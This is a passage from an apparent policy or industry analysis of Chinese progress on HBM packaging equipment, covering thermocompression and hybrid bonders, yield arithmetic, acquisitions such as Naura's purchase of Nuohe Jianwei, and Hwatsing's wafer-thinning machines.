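The evidence is weakest for Microview (Weijian in Chinese). *Bonding and HBM equipment situation*, a defence forum post that cites company websites, says that Microview mass-produces a die bonder that is accurate to 1.5 micrometres and supports thermocompression, and that it has developed a 0.5-micrometre version. Selling many die bonders would show that Microview has the valuable ability to build accurate machines repeatedly, but not that customers use the thermocompression function, let alone that they stack memory with it. The post also credits Capcon (Huafeng in Chinese) with progress on bonders.

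Other companies build simpler die bonders and have reasons to move into more advanced equipment. Hoson, which supplies the LED industry, reported to the Shanghai exchange that its revenue fell 22 per cent in 2025 and that it lost 127 million yuan while trying to expand into chip packaging. 新益昌 (2026) attributes these results to the weak LED market and the cost of the transition. According to 容诚会计师事务所, Autowell has included die bonders in a factory project. A government that needed bonders quickly could redirect these companies' engineers and workshops, though it would be starting with machines designed for much easier work.

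| Company | Tool | Claimed accuracy | Customers for thermocompression | Milestone reached | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrecisioNext | Loong; Loong Advance | ±1 µm; ±0.5 µm | More than ten, unnamed, for prototypes | Working prototype | Press releases |
| Quick Intelligent | Thermocompression bonder | Unknown | Several, unnamed, for samples | Working prototype | Annual report |
| SBT Ultrasonic | Ultrasonic thermocompression bonder | Unknown | Unnamed, with formal orders | Working prototype; validation under way | Broker's note, investor briefing |
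| Microview | Die bonder with thermocompression function | 1.5 µm; 0.5 µm version developed | Unknown | Unclear for thermocompression | Forum post citing company websites |

Chinese makers are still far behind ASMPT, and none has announced anything comparable to the order ASMPT announced in December 2025. A packaging company that serves a leading AI chip foundry ordered 19 thermocompression bonders for high-volume manufacturing, according to Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for 19 TCB tools for AI chip production* (2025). ASMPT was already the customer's only supplier for that step and its "process of record", meaning the customer had settled on ASMPT's machines and method for production.

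### Why a good optical or flip-chip bonder may fail at HBM

PrecisioNext and Microview quote accuracy figures better than the 2 micrometres at which ASMPT's FIREBIRD stacks sixteen layers, so on paper accuracy is not the problem. Quick's list of what it had to develop is a better guide to the difficulty. It includes an ejector for ultra-thin dies, a high-precision bond head, a way to keep surfaces parallel region by region, and heaters that change temperature in rapid pulses. An ordinary die bonder does not need most of these.

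Bonding optical chips also takes less heat and force than bonding HBM. PrecisioNext describes bonding optical chips at 150 to 200°C with 5 to 50 newtons of force, while HBM solder needs roughly 280°C and the leading bonders can press with 300 to 500 newtons. A frame and camera system that stay aligned in optical work may drift in HBM work, because the head gets hotter and the machine bends more under load.

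Flip-chip bonding, in which the machine turns a die face down and places it on its bumps, can be even easier. Usually an oven melts the solder afterwards, so the bonder needs no fast heater. The dies are usually thick enough to stay flat, and there is only one layer. In HBM, bonding each new die reheats the bonds below it, and any tilt in one layer affects the next.

Interposer packages of the kind PrecisioNext sampled are closer to HBM, but bonding them takes a different skill. The Loong can handle chips up to 130 millimetres across, which means heating a very large area evenly despite its tendency to warp. HBM dies are about a tenth of that width and far thinner. A state making AI accelerators needs machines for both jobs. The August 2025 test was a real step towards a machine for interposer packages, but it didn't address HBM.

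Small failure rates also matter less in single-layer products. A machine that spoils 2 per cent of single-layer products would spoil 28 per cent of sixteen-high stacks.

SK hynix's batch method could narrow the gap because it needs a less capable bonder. A Chinese flip-chip bonder with a good thin-die ejector might be ready for that method sooner than for full thermocompression.

### How much HBM equipment is domestic

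An often-repeated figure puts the domestic share of China's key HBM equipment below 5 per cent. It deserves little weight as a measurement because it is hard to trace to an original count, and it is unclear which machines are "key" or whether the share is by number of machines or by value.

For thermocompression bonders alone, the true domestic share is probably close to zero. In August 2025 PrecisioNext wrote of "100% reliance on imported equipment" for CoWoS, especially these bonders. The company had an interest in making the dependence sound alarming, but also in advertising any sales of its own. The orders and samples reported since then would barely raise that share, since none is known to involve an HBM line.

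A broker's report on Quick, *精密焊接为基，半导体设备系列渐成* (2026), puts the five largest makers' share of the world market for thermocompression bonders at about 88 per cent in 2023 and describes the market as mainly a foreign monopoly. The remaining 12 per cent could belong to smaller foreign makers as easily as to Chinese ones, and the 88 per cent figure covers all uses and all countries.

For HBM equipment as a whole, a share below 5 per cent now looks too low. TrendForce's *HBM Etching Equipment Said to Enter a Super Cycle* (2026) reports that Naura, China's leading toolmaker, offers deposition tools, plating machines and via etchers for HBM. Another supplier, U-Precision, says that several leading customers already use its polishers, grinders and dicing tools for chip stacking and advanced packaging. These are the companies' own statements and give no market shares. The only bonder in TrendForce's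 list is a hybrid one, from Maxwell, which suggests that Chinese suppliers have got further with the steps around the thermocompression bonder than with the bonder itself.

Any such percentage will also fluctuate sharply while the industry is small. On a line with fifty bonders, three Chinese machines would raise the domestic share from zero to 6 per cent, whether or not they ran well enough to replace the other forty-seven.

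### Competing with Hanmi in Shanghai

Chinese toolmakers have to win customers who can still consider foreign machines. In March 2026 Hanmi sponsored SEMICON China, the industry's main trade fair in Shanghai, and unveiled two bonders there for mounting processors and HBM on interposers, The Asia Business Daily reported. PrecisioNext had announced its first Chinese samples for the same job seven months earlier. Naura showed a hybrid bonder at the same fair, according to TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026).

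Hanmi exhibited a machine but named no Chinese buyers, so the exhibit is not evidence that it has sold any in China. Some suppliers may already have reduced their sales to China. PrecisioNext says that ASMPT has stopped shipping thermocompression bonders to some Chinese customers, but PrecisioNext competes with ASMPT and is not a neutral source.

A packaging company that can buy foreign bonders has little reason to choose a Chinese one for its lower price. Suppose a domestic machine costs half as much as Hanmi's, saving $1 million. A bonder that builds 62 stacks an hour for 6,000 hours a year makes about 370,000. If the cheaper machine spoiled one more stack in every hundred, and each stack were worth $300 (an invented figure), the buyer would lose $1.1 million a year. A lower price is a stronger reason to buy in less demanding work. SBT's accountants report that some foreign competitors,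 such as Kulicke & Soffa, quote higher prices for comparable ultrasonic machines, and SBT's sales of chip-packaging equipment doubled in 2025.

Continued access to foreign bonders probably slows Chinese bonder makers down, because it takes away customers whose production lines they could use to find and fix faults in their machines. Their present record therefore understates what they could do after a cut-off. A memory maker that could no longer buy from Hanmi would have to lend a local supplier engineers, wafers and time on its production line, and it would accept a worse machine.

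Chinese makers would still have to prove their machines with memory producers after a cut-off. Even ASMPT needed about a year to win another order from SK hynix after its first machines failed there. No Chinese maker is publicly known to have been through even one such round of trial and correction with a memory producer, so they would be starting their first if foreign supply stopped tomorrow.

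## Whether hybrid bonders are harder to copy

China's public record suggests that it is no further behind on hybrid bonders than on thermocompression bonders, even though hybrid bonders work to finer tolerances and in cleaner air. Naura reported in mid-2026 that a customer had verified its hybrid bonding equipment and that it had won batch orders. No Chinese maker of thermocompression bonders has reported both. One reason is that the difficulty of hybrid bonding is spread over several machines, and Chinese companies already make most of them.

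### From polishing to annealing

The hybrid bonding process itself is publicly known. Engineers conceived it in the mid-1980s and industrialised it in the early 2000s, according to *Emerging Copper-to-Copper Bonding Techniques*. Pleschke and Dragoi, who work for EV Group, an Austrian company that sells wafer bonders, describe it in detail in *Hybrid & Fusion Bonding* (2026).

Each of the two surfaces is an insulator, such as silicon dioxide, with copper pads set into it. The manufacturer deposits the insulator and bakes it to drive out gas that would later form bubbles in the joint. A polisher then smooths it to a roughness below 0.5 nanometres, about the width of two atoms. Semiconductor Engineering's *Gearing Up For Hybrid Bonding* gives 0.2 nanometres as the ideal. The polisher also has to leave the copper 3 to 5 nanometres lower than the insulator across a whole 300-millimetre wafer,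 because the pads never meet if the copper is too low, and it pushes the insulators apart if it is too high.

Next, a plasma (an electrically charged gas) makes the insulator chemically reactive, and a water treatment prepares it to bond. The bonder aligns the two surfaces and brings them into contact at room temperature. The insulators stick together at once, without glue or solder, but a gap of several nanometres still separates the copper pads.

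Heating in a furnace closes that gap, because copper expands nearly four times as much as silicon dioxide. Pleschke and Dragoi's rule of thumb is that copper rises 1 nanometre per micrometre of thickness for every 50 degrees of heating. Heating a pad 1 micrometre thick from 20 to 350°C therefore raises it by about 6.6 nanometres. Two facing pads that each started 5 nanometres low would close the 10-nanometre gap and press against each other. Heating at 300 to 400°C for one to two hours fuses the copper and strengthens the bond between the insulators. Without the plasma treatment, bonding the insulators strongly would require more than 1,000 degrees, which is far too hot for a finished chip.

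In one respect, a hybrid bonder is simpler than a thermocompression bonder, because it needs no fast heater and no way to control a die floating on molten solder. The difficulty shifts to the polisher, the plasma chamber and the cleaning machine.

### What one particle does

A soldered stack tolerates some dirt because underfill or film holds the dies together. Hybrid bonding uses neither, as Zhou, Kwon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Critical Challenges with Copper Hybrid Bonding for Chip-to-Wafer Memory Stacking*, a paper from the memory maker Micron. The surfaces stick only where they touch, and a particle holds them apart over an area much wider than itself.

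Chen and Gupta (2025), in *YAP+*, a model of hybrid bonding yield, fitted a simple formula to published measurements. For a particle near the centre of a wafer, with both quantities in micrometres:

radius of the void ≈ 230 × √(thickness of the particle)

A particle 1 micrometre thick thus leaves a void 460 micrometres across. The void breaks about 1,700 connections if the copper pads are 10 micrometres apart, and about 170,000 if they are 1 micrometre apart. Filtering out all but the smallest particles helps only partly, because a particle a tenth as thick still leaves a void about a third as wide. Zhou and colleagues cite a much lower ratio, with voids about twenty times the size of the particle. Even a 20-micrometre void would cover about three pads spaced 10 micrometres apart, and losing a single signal connection can ruin a die.

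The effect on yield depends on how many particles land on each die. If every one of them is fatal, then

yield of one bond = e^(−particles per cm² × die area in cm²)

Chen and Gupta assume 0.1 particles per square centimetre, which is typical of a cleanroom of the standard they consider necessary. The base of an HBM4 stack covers 1.4 square centimetres, so a bond of that size would succeed 87 per cent of the time, and a stack with sixteen such bonds about 11 per cent. With a tenth as many particles, the stack's success rate would rise to 80 per cent. Real stacks should do somewhat better, because a void over spare or dummy pads does no harm. Chen and Gupta found that clustering the critical pads together, roughly as HBM does, reduces the losses.

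Experts differ on how clean a room hybrid bonding needs. TechSearch International (2025), a packaging consultancy, says at least class 100, which allows a hundred particles of half a micrometre or larger in each cubic foot of air. Chen and Gupta say class 1, which allows only one. Chip factories routinely meet the stricter standard, but packaging plants have traditionally had much dirtier air. A state would probably do better to put hybrid bonders in a chip factory than to upgrade a packaging plant.

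### How accurate the bonder has to be

Current HBM needs a placement accuracy of about 2 micrometres, while the specifications for joining whole wafers have fallen below 100 nanometres. The reason is that hybrid bonding allows much smaller pads. Chen and Gupta cite a recommendation that the total misalignment stay within half the diameter of a pad. If each pad is half as wide as the pitch, the distance from one pad's centre to the next, this gives

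largest permitted misalignment = pitch ÷ 4

The copper pads can be misaligned by at most a quarter of the pitch, which is 2.5 micrometres at a pitch of 10 micrometres, 250 nanometres at 1 micrometre, and 100 nanometres at 0.4 micrometres. Manufacturers aim for much smaller errors because misalignment reduces the overlap between pads, which raises the electrical resistance, and brings the copper closer to the neighbouring pad.

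The 100-nanometre figure therefore applies to very dense connections, which HBM doesn't need yet. Zhou and colleagues were working on memory with a pitch just under 10 micrometres. A hybrid bonder for that memory might need to be accurate only to 0.8 micrometres, which is what Kulicke & Soffa requires of a thermocompression bonder at the same pitch. A state that wanted only HBM could use a less accurate machine than the ones toolmakers advertise. It would still need the same cleanliness, because a particle leaves the same void whatever the pitch.

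A hybrid bonder that aligns parts to within 100 nanometres must control effects that a thermocompression bonder can ignore. To keep the corner of an HBM4-sized die within that distance, its rotation error can be no more than 0.0007 degrees, about a fifteenth of the figure ASMPT quotes for its FIREBIRD's angular accuracy. Temperature is an even tighter constraint when the machine joins whole wafers. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree, so if one 300-millimetre wafer is a quarter of a degree warmer than the other, their edges are misaligned by about 100 nanometres.

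### Bonding whole wafers

A wafer-to-wafer bonder makes all its connections at once. The machine uses microscopes to find an alignment mark near each of two opposite edges, then aligns the wafers. A pin gently presses the centre of one wafer, and the bond spreads outwards by itself in a wave that squeezes out the air. Pleschke and Dragoi explain that a wave that moves too fast can stretch the wafer and shift the pattern. Engineers can correct a sideways shift or a rotation with a simple offset. Stretching is harder to correct and varies from place to place, so engineers now measure many points on each bonded pair and use the results to adjust the machine.

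Wafer-to-wafer bonding is the more mature form of hybrid bonding. Manufacturers have long used it in volume for camera sensors and, more recently, for 3D NAND, the layered flash memory in phones and solid-state drives. One contact joins roughly 450 HBM-sized dies, so the machine can spend longer on alignment. Neither wafer has been cut, which keeps the surfaces clean.

The drawback of stacking whole wafers is that some good dies are bonded to bad ones. If 90 per cent of the dies on each wafer work (an invented figure), then even with perfect bonding, 81 per cent of pairs would work, 43 per cent of eight-die stacks and 19 per cent of sixteen-die stacks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that stacking whole wafers is not economically feasible for HBM. A government with no other source of HBM might still accept the cost, particularly for shorter stacks.

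### Bonding single dies

A die-to-wafer bonder avoids this waste because it places only dies that have passed a test. But the manufacturer has to cut the wafer first, and cutting makes dust. When Zhou and colleagues diced a wafer with a laser, the number of particles rose sevenfold and hardly any dies remained clean enough to bond. They got much better results by cutting a shallow groove with a laser, cleaning out the debris and etching through the rest with plasma.

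Another problem is that the reactive surfaces deteriorate while the dies wait to be bonded. At 1,000 dies an hour, filling 450 positions sixteen deep takes about seven hours. Zhou and colleagues tested three insulators with three plasmas. An argon and oxygen plasma kept all three insulators ready to bond for at least two hours, and one of them, silicon carbonitride, for up to twelve. With the wrong combination of insulator and plasma, a manufacturer's last dies might not stick even if the bonder placed them perfectly.

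The team's hardest problem was the glue that holds the thin bottom wafer to its carrier. Most of these glues cannot withstand more than about 200 degrees, well below the usual annealing temperature. Two glues sold for use above 300 degrees still produced voids or peeling. When the team annealed at 180 degrees instead, the copper pads joined well, but the insulator between them was porous and copper spread along it, which could cause leakage. The team finally replaced the glue with a thin inorganic film. A state that copied only the bonder would still have to find a way to hold the wafer to its carrier during annealing.

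A manufacturer also cannot simply apply what it has learned from bonding whole wafers. Chip Scale Review (2023) reported that polishing methods for whole wafers do not transfer directly to single dies. The best machines at the time placed dies to within about 200 nanometres, twice the error now permitted for whole wafers.

A compromise is to place the dies on a carrier first and then bond them all to the wafer at once. This takes the slow placement step away from the reactive surfaces. According to Pleschke and Dragoi, however, the errors from both steps add up.

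### Whether the machines have to be integrated

Applied Materials' *Why the World Needs an Integrated Chiplet-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonder* argues that a single sealed system should handle surface treatment, bonding and inspection, to limit contamination and waiting time. If that is right, a state would have to copy several machines and make them work together. Applied and Besi began working together in 2020 and unveiled their integrated system, Kinex, about five years later, in October 2025, according to 권's *어플라이드, 베시 지분 20%로…AI칩 '하이브리드 본딩' 경쟁 가열* (2026).

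Applied sells the integrated system, so it has an interest in promoting it, but it acknowledges in its own article that leading logic chip factories already use stand-alone bonders and that AMD has sold processors with hybrid-bonded memory since 2022. Integration probably raises yield, but a state could start production without it.

South Korean toolmakers are a better guide to how long the bonder alone takes to develop. Hanwha, which had successfully broken into thermocompression bonding, delivered its first hybrid bonder in 2022 and took until February 2026 to finish the second generation, which still had to pass customer evaluation. Hanmi planned to show a prototype of its second-generation hybrid bonder by the end of 2026. Both companies could buy parts anywhere and knew the memory makers well.

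### What Chinese companies already know

China's leading toolmakers started out making machines for chip factories, where nanometre-scale surfaces and clean rooms are normal. Naura makes etchers, deposition tools and cleaning machines. Piotech specialises in deposition, including the insulating films that hybrid bonding needs. 박 (2026) reports in *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* that Hwatsing has supplied polishers to the HBM line of a major Chinese memory maker. AMEC, the leading Chinese maker of etchers, has a machine in trials with a major customer for plasma dicing, which Zhou and colleagues found to be the cleanest type of cutting. AMEC aims to cover more than 70 per cent of advanced packaging equipment within five years.

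These companies also have far more money than the makers of thermocompression bonders. Figures in *利好突袭！半导体“大牛股”发布“炸裂”业绩* (黄, 2026) imply that Piotech spent about 420 million yuan ($63 million) on R&D in the first half of 2026. That is three times what Quick Intelligent spent in the whole of 2025, though Piotech presumably spent much of it on deposition tools.

YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, has experience using hybrid bonders. Its Xtacking design bonds a wafer of memory cells to a wafer of control circuits, and it has sold chips made this way in volume for years. Its engineers therefore know how to polish, activate and align wafers in routine production. YMTC also controls XMC, a contract chipmaker that is trying to apply this experience to HBM. *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that XMC began developing HBM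 packaging based on YMTC's hybrid bonding technology about two years earlier, and bought equipment for around 3,000 wafers a month. XMC was still working on its vias at the time of the report.

YMTC's record is only limited evidence about toolmaking, because operating a bonder is different from building one. Its flash memory also needs only one bond between two wafers, whereas even a modest HBM stack has eight memory dies. But YMTC could help a Chinese toolmaker as a customer, since it already knows how a good wafer bonder performs and can diagnose faults in a new one. No Chinese memory maker has comparable experience of stacking DRAM with thermocompression.

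The foreign lead in hybrid bonding is also more recent. Besi has about 70 per cent of the market, but the market is small. Yicai Global's *China’s Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* (2026) reported that Yole Group, a research firm, expects it to reach $397 million in 2030. Hanmi's chairman put the price of a machine at more than 10 billion won, so $397 million would buy fewer than sixty machines a year. No company has yet spent a decade fixing faults in hundreds of hybrid bonders on HBM lines, so a newcomer has less hidden experience to reproduce.

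### How far Chinese hybrid bonders have got

Naura has the strongest claim. It launched its die-to-wafer machine, the Qomola HPD30, in March 2026, and TrendForce reported at the time that Naura was among the first in China to complete process verification of such a tool at a customer's site. 张 (2026), in *设备龙头北方华创4.05亿收购诺合键维，先进封装布局提速*, reports that Naura listed both wafer-to-wafer and die-to-wafer equipment in its half-year results and mentioned completed verification and batch orders. Yicai Global attributes the verification and orders to the HPD30. Park (박) likewise says that Naura had launched two 300-millimetre bonders but that only the die-to-wafer model had reached customer use.

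However, Naura's results omit the details that matter most for HBM. The company has not named the customer or the product, and "batch" could mean a handful of machines. The HPD30 appears to be qualified for some process, but that process may be much easier than stacking sixteen memory chips.

| Company | Type of hybrid bonder | Furthest stage reported | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | Die-to-wafer | Customer verification complete; batch orders | Half-year results |
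| Naura | Wafer-to-wafer | Launched | Half-year results |
| Piotech | Both | Repeat orders for a production model, type unspecified | Broker's report |
| iSABers | Both | Volume production at ±50 nm | Investor news site |
| Maxwell | For stacking DRAM dies | Delivered; customer validation under way | Broker's report |
| 百傲化学 | Unspecified | Delivered; customer validation under way | Broker's report |

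Piotech's half-year report lists hybrid bonders for both wafers and dies, along with simpler fusion bonders, which join only the insulators. Its revenue rose 49 per cent, but this is weak evidence that its bonders are selling, because the company attributes the growth to its advanced products in general, and most of those it names are deposition tools. The claim of repeat orders comes from a report by the broker Dongxing Securities, cited by 张. Repeat orders are more informative than first orders because they suggest that the customer was satisfied with the first machine.

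iSABers, a specialist in bonding equipment, has the most impressive reported accuracy. According to 中财网's *中微公司增资青禾晶元 补全混合键合设备关键拼图* (2026), it is mass-producing bonders for both chips and wafers that align to within 50 nanometres. Chen and Gupta give 50 nanometres as the best that either method can currently achieve, so iSABers would be level with the world's leaders. However, the claim is weakly supported, because the source is an investor news site and gives no test conditions. iSABers also runs a bonding service for other companies, which lets it find faults in its own machines.

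Maxwell's machine is the only one in the table designed specifically to join DRAM dies into HBM. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware found no indication of how ready it or the other Chinese HBM tools were for mass production, and in October Maxwell's customers were still validating it.

### The October acquisitions

On 15 October 2026, Naura agreed to buy Nuohe Jianwei, a Beijing maker of hybrid bonders, for 405 million yuan ($60.5 million). Two days earlier, AMEC announced that it would invest up to 35 million yuan more in iSABers, according to Securities Daily's *混合键合设备国产化驶入快车道* (2026). TrendForce's *Chinese Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers Draw in New Investment* (2026) reports that AMEC had already co-led a funding round of about 500 million yuan for iSABers. According to Hsiao's *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (2026), the toolmakers are making these deals because export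 controls limit China's access to the tools for making smaller transistors, so stacking chips more densely is one of the few ways left to improve them.

The purchases help show which skills the big toolmakers lacked. 金融界's *北方华创拟4.05亿元收购诺合键维，加码混合键合设备布局* (2026) lists Nuohe Jianwei's strengths as optical alignment, compensation algorithms, motion control, vibration control and bond head design, but not polishing, plasma treatment or cleaning. Naura calls the two businesses complementary, which fits the view that front-end toolmakers find surface preparation easier than precision mechanics. But Naura may also have wanted to absorb a competitor.

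Nuohe Jianwei was founded in April 2025, and by October 2026 it said it had repeat orders and machines that aligned to within nanometres. But it had bought an existing business, including its equipment, intellectual property and research team, so those eighteen months are far too short an estimate of how long it would take to replicate a hybrid bonder.

The company had not reached mass production either. Naura says the product was still going through technical changes, validation and market introduction, and the company lost 9.4 million yuan in the first half of 2026. Naura paid about 94 million yuan ($14 million) more than the company's net assets. That premium would be low for a machine ready to stack HBM, but it may not be a fair measure of the machine's readiness, because Naura's chairman sits on the investment committee of the fund that sold the company.

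Foreign companies are making similar deals. In October 2026, Applied agreed to raise its stake in Besi from 9 to about 20 per cent, subject to an antitrust review. Surface treatment and precise placement are evidently hard for one company to master together, even without export controls.

### How the height limit bought time

HBM makers have so far managed without hybrid bonding in large part because JEDEC relaxed its limit on stack height, from 720 micrometres in the previous generation to 775 in HBM4. The height is limited because a stack has to sit level with the processor beside it so that one cooler can cover both.

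A hybrid bonder would save around 80 micrometres in a sixteen-high stack by closing the 5-micrometre gaps between dies. The new limit's extra 55 micrometres gave manufacturers about two-thirds as much room without any new machine. 권 reports that SEMES, Samsung's equipment subsidiary, expects HBM makers to use hybrid bonding in earnest only after HBM5.

Stacks will eventually reach the height limit again. Going from sixteen dies to twenty adds another 100 to 120 micrometres if the dies stay 20 to 25 micrometres thick and the gaps between them stay the same size. Manufacturers would then need thinner dies, smaller gaps or another change to the standard.

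Chinese memory makers have more room under JEDEC's height limit. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, planned to start mass production of HBM3 in 2026, and an HBM3 stack can have as few as eight memory dies. Eight dies 50 micrometres thick, with 5-micrometre gaps, come to 440 micrometres before the base die, well under even the old limit. A state making its own accelerators could also ignore JEDEC and design a cooler for taller stacks, although heat would have to travel further through them. A state without a hybrid bonder could therefore still make HBM, but there would be a limit to how good that memory could become.

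### Which type China could master first

Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonders are probably the easiest of the three types for China to bring into volume production, even though they need the finest alignment. The machine makes one careful placement at a time on clean, uncut wafers, Chinese companies already make the surrounding equipment, and YMTC could test the results. The main uncertainty is whether Chinese toolmakers can keep alignment within 100 nanometres across whole wafers for months. A cut-off state could also use these bonders to stack memory without a die bonder, though this would be wasteful.

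Die-to-wafer hybrid bonders are the hardest to turn into a working HBM line. Hybrid bonding requires cleanliness, but handling single dies adds dust and delays, and no company yet uses these bonders for HBM in volume. Naura's orders suggest that China can build the machine, but they are much weaker evidence that it could use it to stack sixteen dies at a tolerable yield.

Thermocompression bonders are easier to copy than die-to-wafer hybrid bonders, because they tolerate dirt and their accuracy requirements are about a decade old. China has a weaker record with them, probably because Naura and Piotech put their effort into hybrid bonding and left thermocompression to smaller companies such as Quick Intelligent. After a cut-off, the government would have good reason to move some of Naura's and Piotech's engineers to thermocompression, because it is the method used to make HBM today.

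## Wafer thinning and dicing tools

A state also has to turn thick wafers into very thin dies, whichever bonder it builds. China has made more progress on the tools for this than on thermocompression bonders. Hwatsing, whose polishers already run on a Chinese HBM line, has had batch orders for thinning machines since 2025, and its customers include leading Chinese memory makers. But it is still designing its own spindles and grinding wheels, which are among the hardest parts of a grinder to get right.

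### From a thick wafer to a loose die

A sixteen-high stack requires wafers 20 to 25 micrometres thick, so thinning a 775-micrometre wafer for one removes about 97 per cent of the silicon. The stiffness of a plate varies with the cube of its thickness, so a 25-micrometre wafer is about 30,000 times easier to bend than one of full thickness. Without support, it would curl under the stress in its wiring layers.

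Before thinning, a trimming machine cuts away the wafer's rounded rim. Otherwise the grinder would leave a thin, sharp overhang that chips easily. Hwatsing's share prospectus, 华海清科 (2026), lists trimmers for this job and separate edge polishers that remove the small cracks left by cutting and grinding.

A temporary bonder then glues the wafer face down to a glass or silicon carrier. The layer of glue has to be very even, because the grinder makes the top of the whole sandwich parallel to the table underneath:

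thickness of silicon = height of sandwich − carrier − glue

If the glue is 2 micrometres thicker on one side, the silicon ends up 2 micrometres thinner there, however good the grinder is. The glue must also withstand the later steps, which was the hardest problem for Zhou and colleagues, and then come off cleanly.

The grinder holds the carrier by suction on a porous ceramic table. The table and a diamond-studded wheel both spin as the wheel moves down. A coarse wheel removes most of the unwanted silicon and a finer one removes the rest, but both leave cracks below the surface. The strength of a brittle material is inversely proportional to the square root of the depth of its worst crack, so a crack four times as deep halves the stress a die can bear. The damaged layer also warps the wafer. A polisher or etcher therefore removes this layer.

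Another etch exposes the vias. A laser, heat or gentle peeling then frees the wafer from its carrier, and tape stretched across a frame supports it instead. Too much force at this point cracks the wafer, and leftover glue can spoil the next bond.

The traditional dicing machine is a saw with a thin diamond blade, which is fast but chips the edges of the dies. A die the size of an HBM4 base has 48 millimetres of edge, so sixteen of them have about 76 centimetres. Chipping anywhere along that length can grow into a crack when the bonder heats and presses the die. A laser avoids the force of the blade but heats the silicon and scatters debris. Plasma dicing etches all the cutting lanes at once without touching the wafer, but it leaves metal in the lanes largely intact, so the manufacturer has to remove the metal first.

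### What a few micrometres do to a stack

Engineers measure evenness as total thickness variation, the difference between the thickest and thinnest points on a wafer. If a grinder aims for 25 micrometres and leaves a variation of 3 micrometres, the dies range from 23.5 to 26.5 micrometres. The slope within a single die matters little because, if the thickness changes smoothly from the centre of the wafer to its edge, it changes by only about a quarter of a micrometre across one die, while the gap between dies is 5 micrometres.

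The differences between dies matter more because they add up:

stack error from a shared offset = error per die × number of dies

stack error from random scatter = error per die × √(number of dies)

If every die were 1.5 micrometres too thick, a twelve-die stack would be 18 micrometres too tall and a sixteen-die stack 24. The larger error is nearly half of the 55 micrometres that JEDEC added to the height limit for HBM4. If the manufacturer picked dies at random from the whole range of thicknesses, nearly all twelve-die stacks would be within 9 micrometres of the intended height and nearly all sixteen-die stacks within about 10. Consistent grinding errors therefore do more harm than random ones, but engineers can correct a consistent error once they have measured it.

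The vias set a tighter limit. The grinder must stop just short of their buried copper ends, because a wheel that touches copper smears it across the silicon, where it can damage transistors. If the target is to leave 3 micrometres of silicon over the vias (an invented figure), a total variation of 3 micrometres leaves between 1.5 and 4.5, which the etcher can remove. With a variation of more than 6 micrometres, the wheel would hit some vias while others stayed deeply buried. The depth of the vias also varies.

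Hidden cracks are worse than broken wafers. A manufacturer that breaks one wafer in a hundred loses 1 per cent of its dies and knows immediately. If one die in a hundred has a hidden crack and fails after stacking, the manufacturer loses 15 per cent of its sixteen-die stacks.

### Why Japanese grinders are hard to match

Two Japanese companies, Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu, lead the Chinese market for thinning machines. Disco began in the 1930s as a maker of grinding wheels, and Tokyo Seimitsu also makes precision measuring instruments, so each started with one of the skills needed to build a good grinder.

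The spindle, the rotating shaft that carries the wheel, has to keep its angle to the table almost perfectly constant under load. An error of 1 micrometre between the centre and the edge of a wafer corresponds to a tilt of about 0.0004 degrees, one-thirtieth of what Besi allows on its older thermocompression bonder. Precision spindles often turn on a thin film of air, which avoids the vibration of ball bearings but has to stay stiff as the wheel presses on the silicon. A grinder can correct a steady tilt by adjusting the table, but a tilt that changes as the spindle warms up is much harder to correct.

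The grinding wheel is a consumable made of diamond grains held in a softer material, which has to wear away at the right rate so that blunt grains fall out and expose sharp ones. If this material is too hard, the wheel goes blunt and cracks the silicon. If it is too soft, the wheel wears out quickly and its height drifts. An engineer who cut up a Disco wheel could measure the grains and analyse the material around them, but would still have to work out the mixing and firing process by trial and error. Diamond supply should not be a problem for China, which makes most of the world's synthetic diamond.

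Because the wheel wears, the spindle's position can't be used to determine the wafer's thickness, so the machine has to measure the wafer as it grinds. A contact probe measures the height of the whole stack, including the glue. Infrared light passes through silicon and reflects from both its faces, so an optical gauge can measure the silicon alone. Hwatsing measures a few key points without contact, then uses software to predict how to correct the shape of the surface.

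The established makers have also ground many kinds of wafer for decades and know which wheel, speed and pressure suit each one. A newcomer cannot get this knowledge just by buying a machine. But a cut-off state would need far less of it than Disco has, because it would make only one or two memory products and could test recipes on those alone.

Hwatsing may be able to make up for a less accurate grinder with a better polisher. Its GP300 machine grinds, polishes and cleans wafers. It maps each wafer's thickness after grinding, then presses harder on some zones than others while polishing. Polishing is Hwatsing's strength, and the company had shipped more than 1,000 polishers by April 2026.

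### How far Chinese machines have got

In its June 2026 reply to questions from the Shanghai exchange, Hwatsing states that its thinning machines began passing customer validation in 2023 and that it began receiving batch orders for them in 2025. It had shipped more than twenty and had orders for another 39. Combined revenue from thinning machines, trimmers and edge polishers was zero in 2023, 31 million yuan in 2024, 121 million ($18 million) in 2025 and 92 million in the first quarter of 2026. These figures support Hwatsing's account and show that a machine can pass validation a year or two before customers buy it in quantity.

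Hwatsing ranks itself third in China, but it is a distant third, with at most 4 per cent of a market for thinning machines that it puts at about 3 billion yuan in 2025. Its orders for this whole group of machines were worth 603 million yuan at the end of May. If all of that were for the 39 thinning machines, they would cost about 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) each, roughly the price of a thermocompression bonder.

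Hwatsing (华海清科) claims to thin stacked wafers to less than 5 micrometres, with a variation of 0.2 micrometres. On paper, that is far better than HBM4 requires. However, its prospectus describes 0.2 as the best result, which reveals little about how consistently the equipment performs over many wafers. Stacked wafers may also be easier to thin evenly than HBM wafers on temporary carriers, because a second wafer supports each one permanently, with no soft glue in between. Hwatsing also claims to beat foreign rivals on final thickness and evenness, but concedes in its risk warnings that its equipment has had fewer chances to prove itself on the most advanced production lines.

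The newest machine is also the most relevant to HBM. Park reports that Hwatsing first shipped a new 300-millimetre thinning machine for advanced memory in the first half of 2026. This is probably the GH300, which Hwatsing already listed among its customer-validated models in June. If so, validation took six months at most. Six months is possible for a company with earlier models in the same factories, but too short to show how the machine performs over a year of production.

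Hwatsing's less advanced projects include a machine that thins the middle of a wafer and leaves a thick ring around the edge for support (the TAIKO method). The company has built a first prototype. It also sells what it calls dicing machines, but the ones it describes trim wafer edges, so they are not evidence that it can separate thin memory dies.

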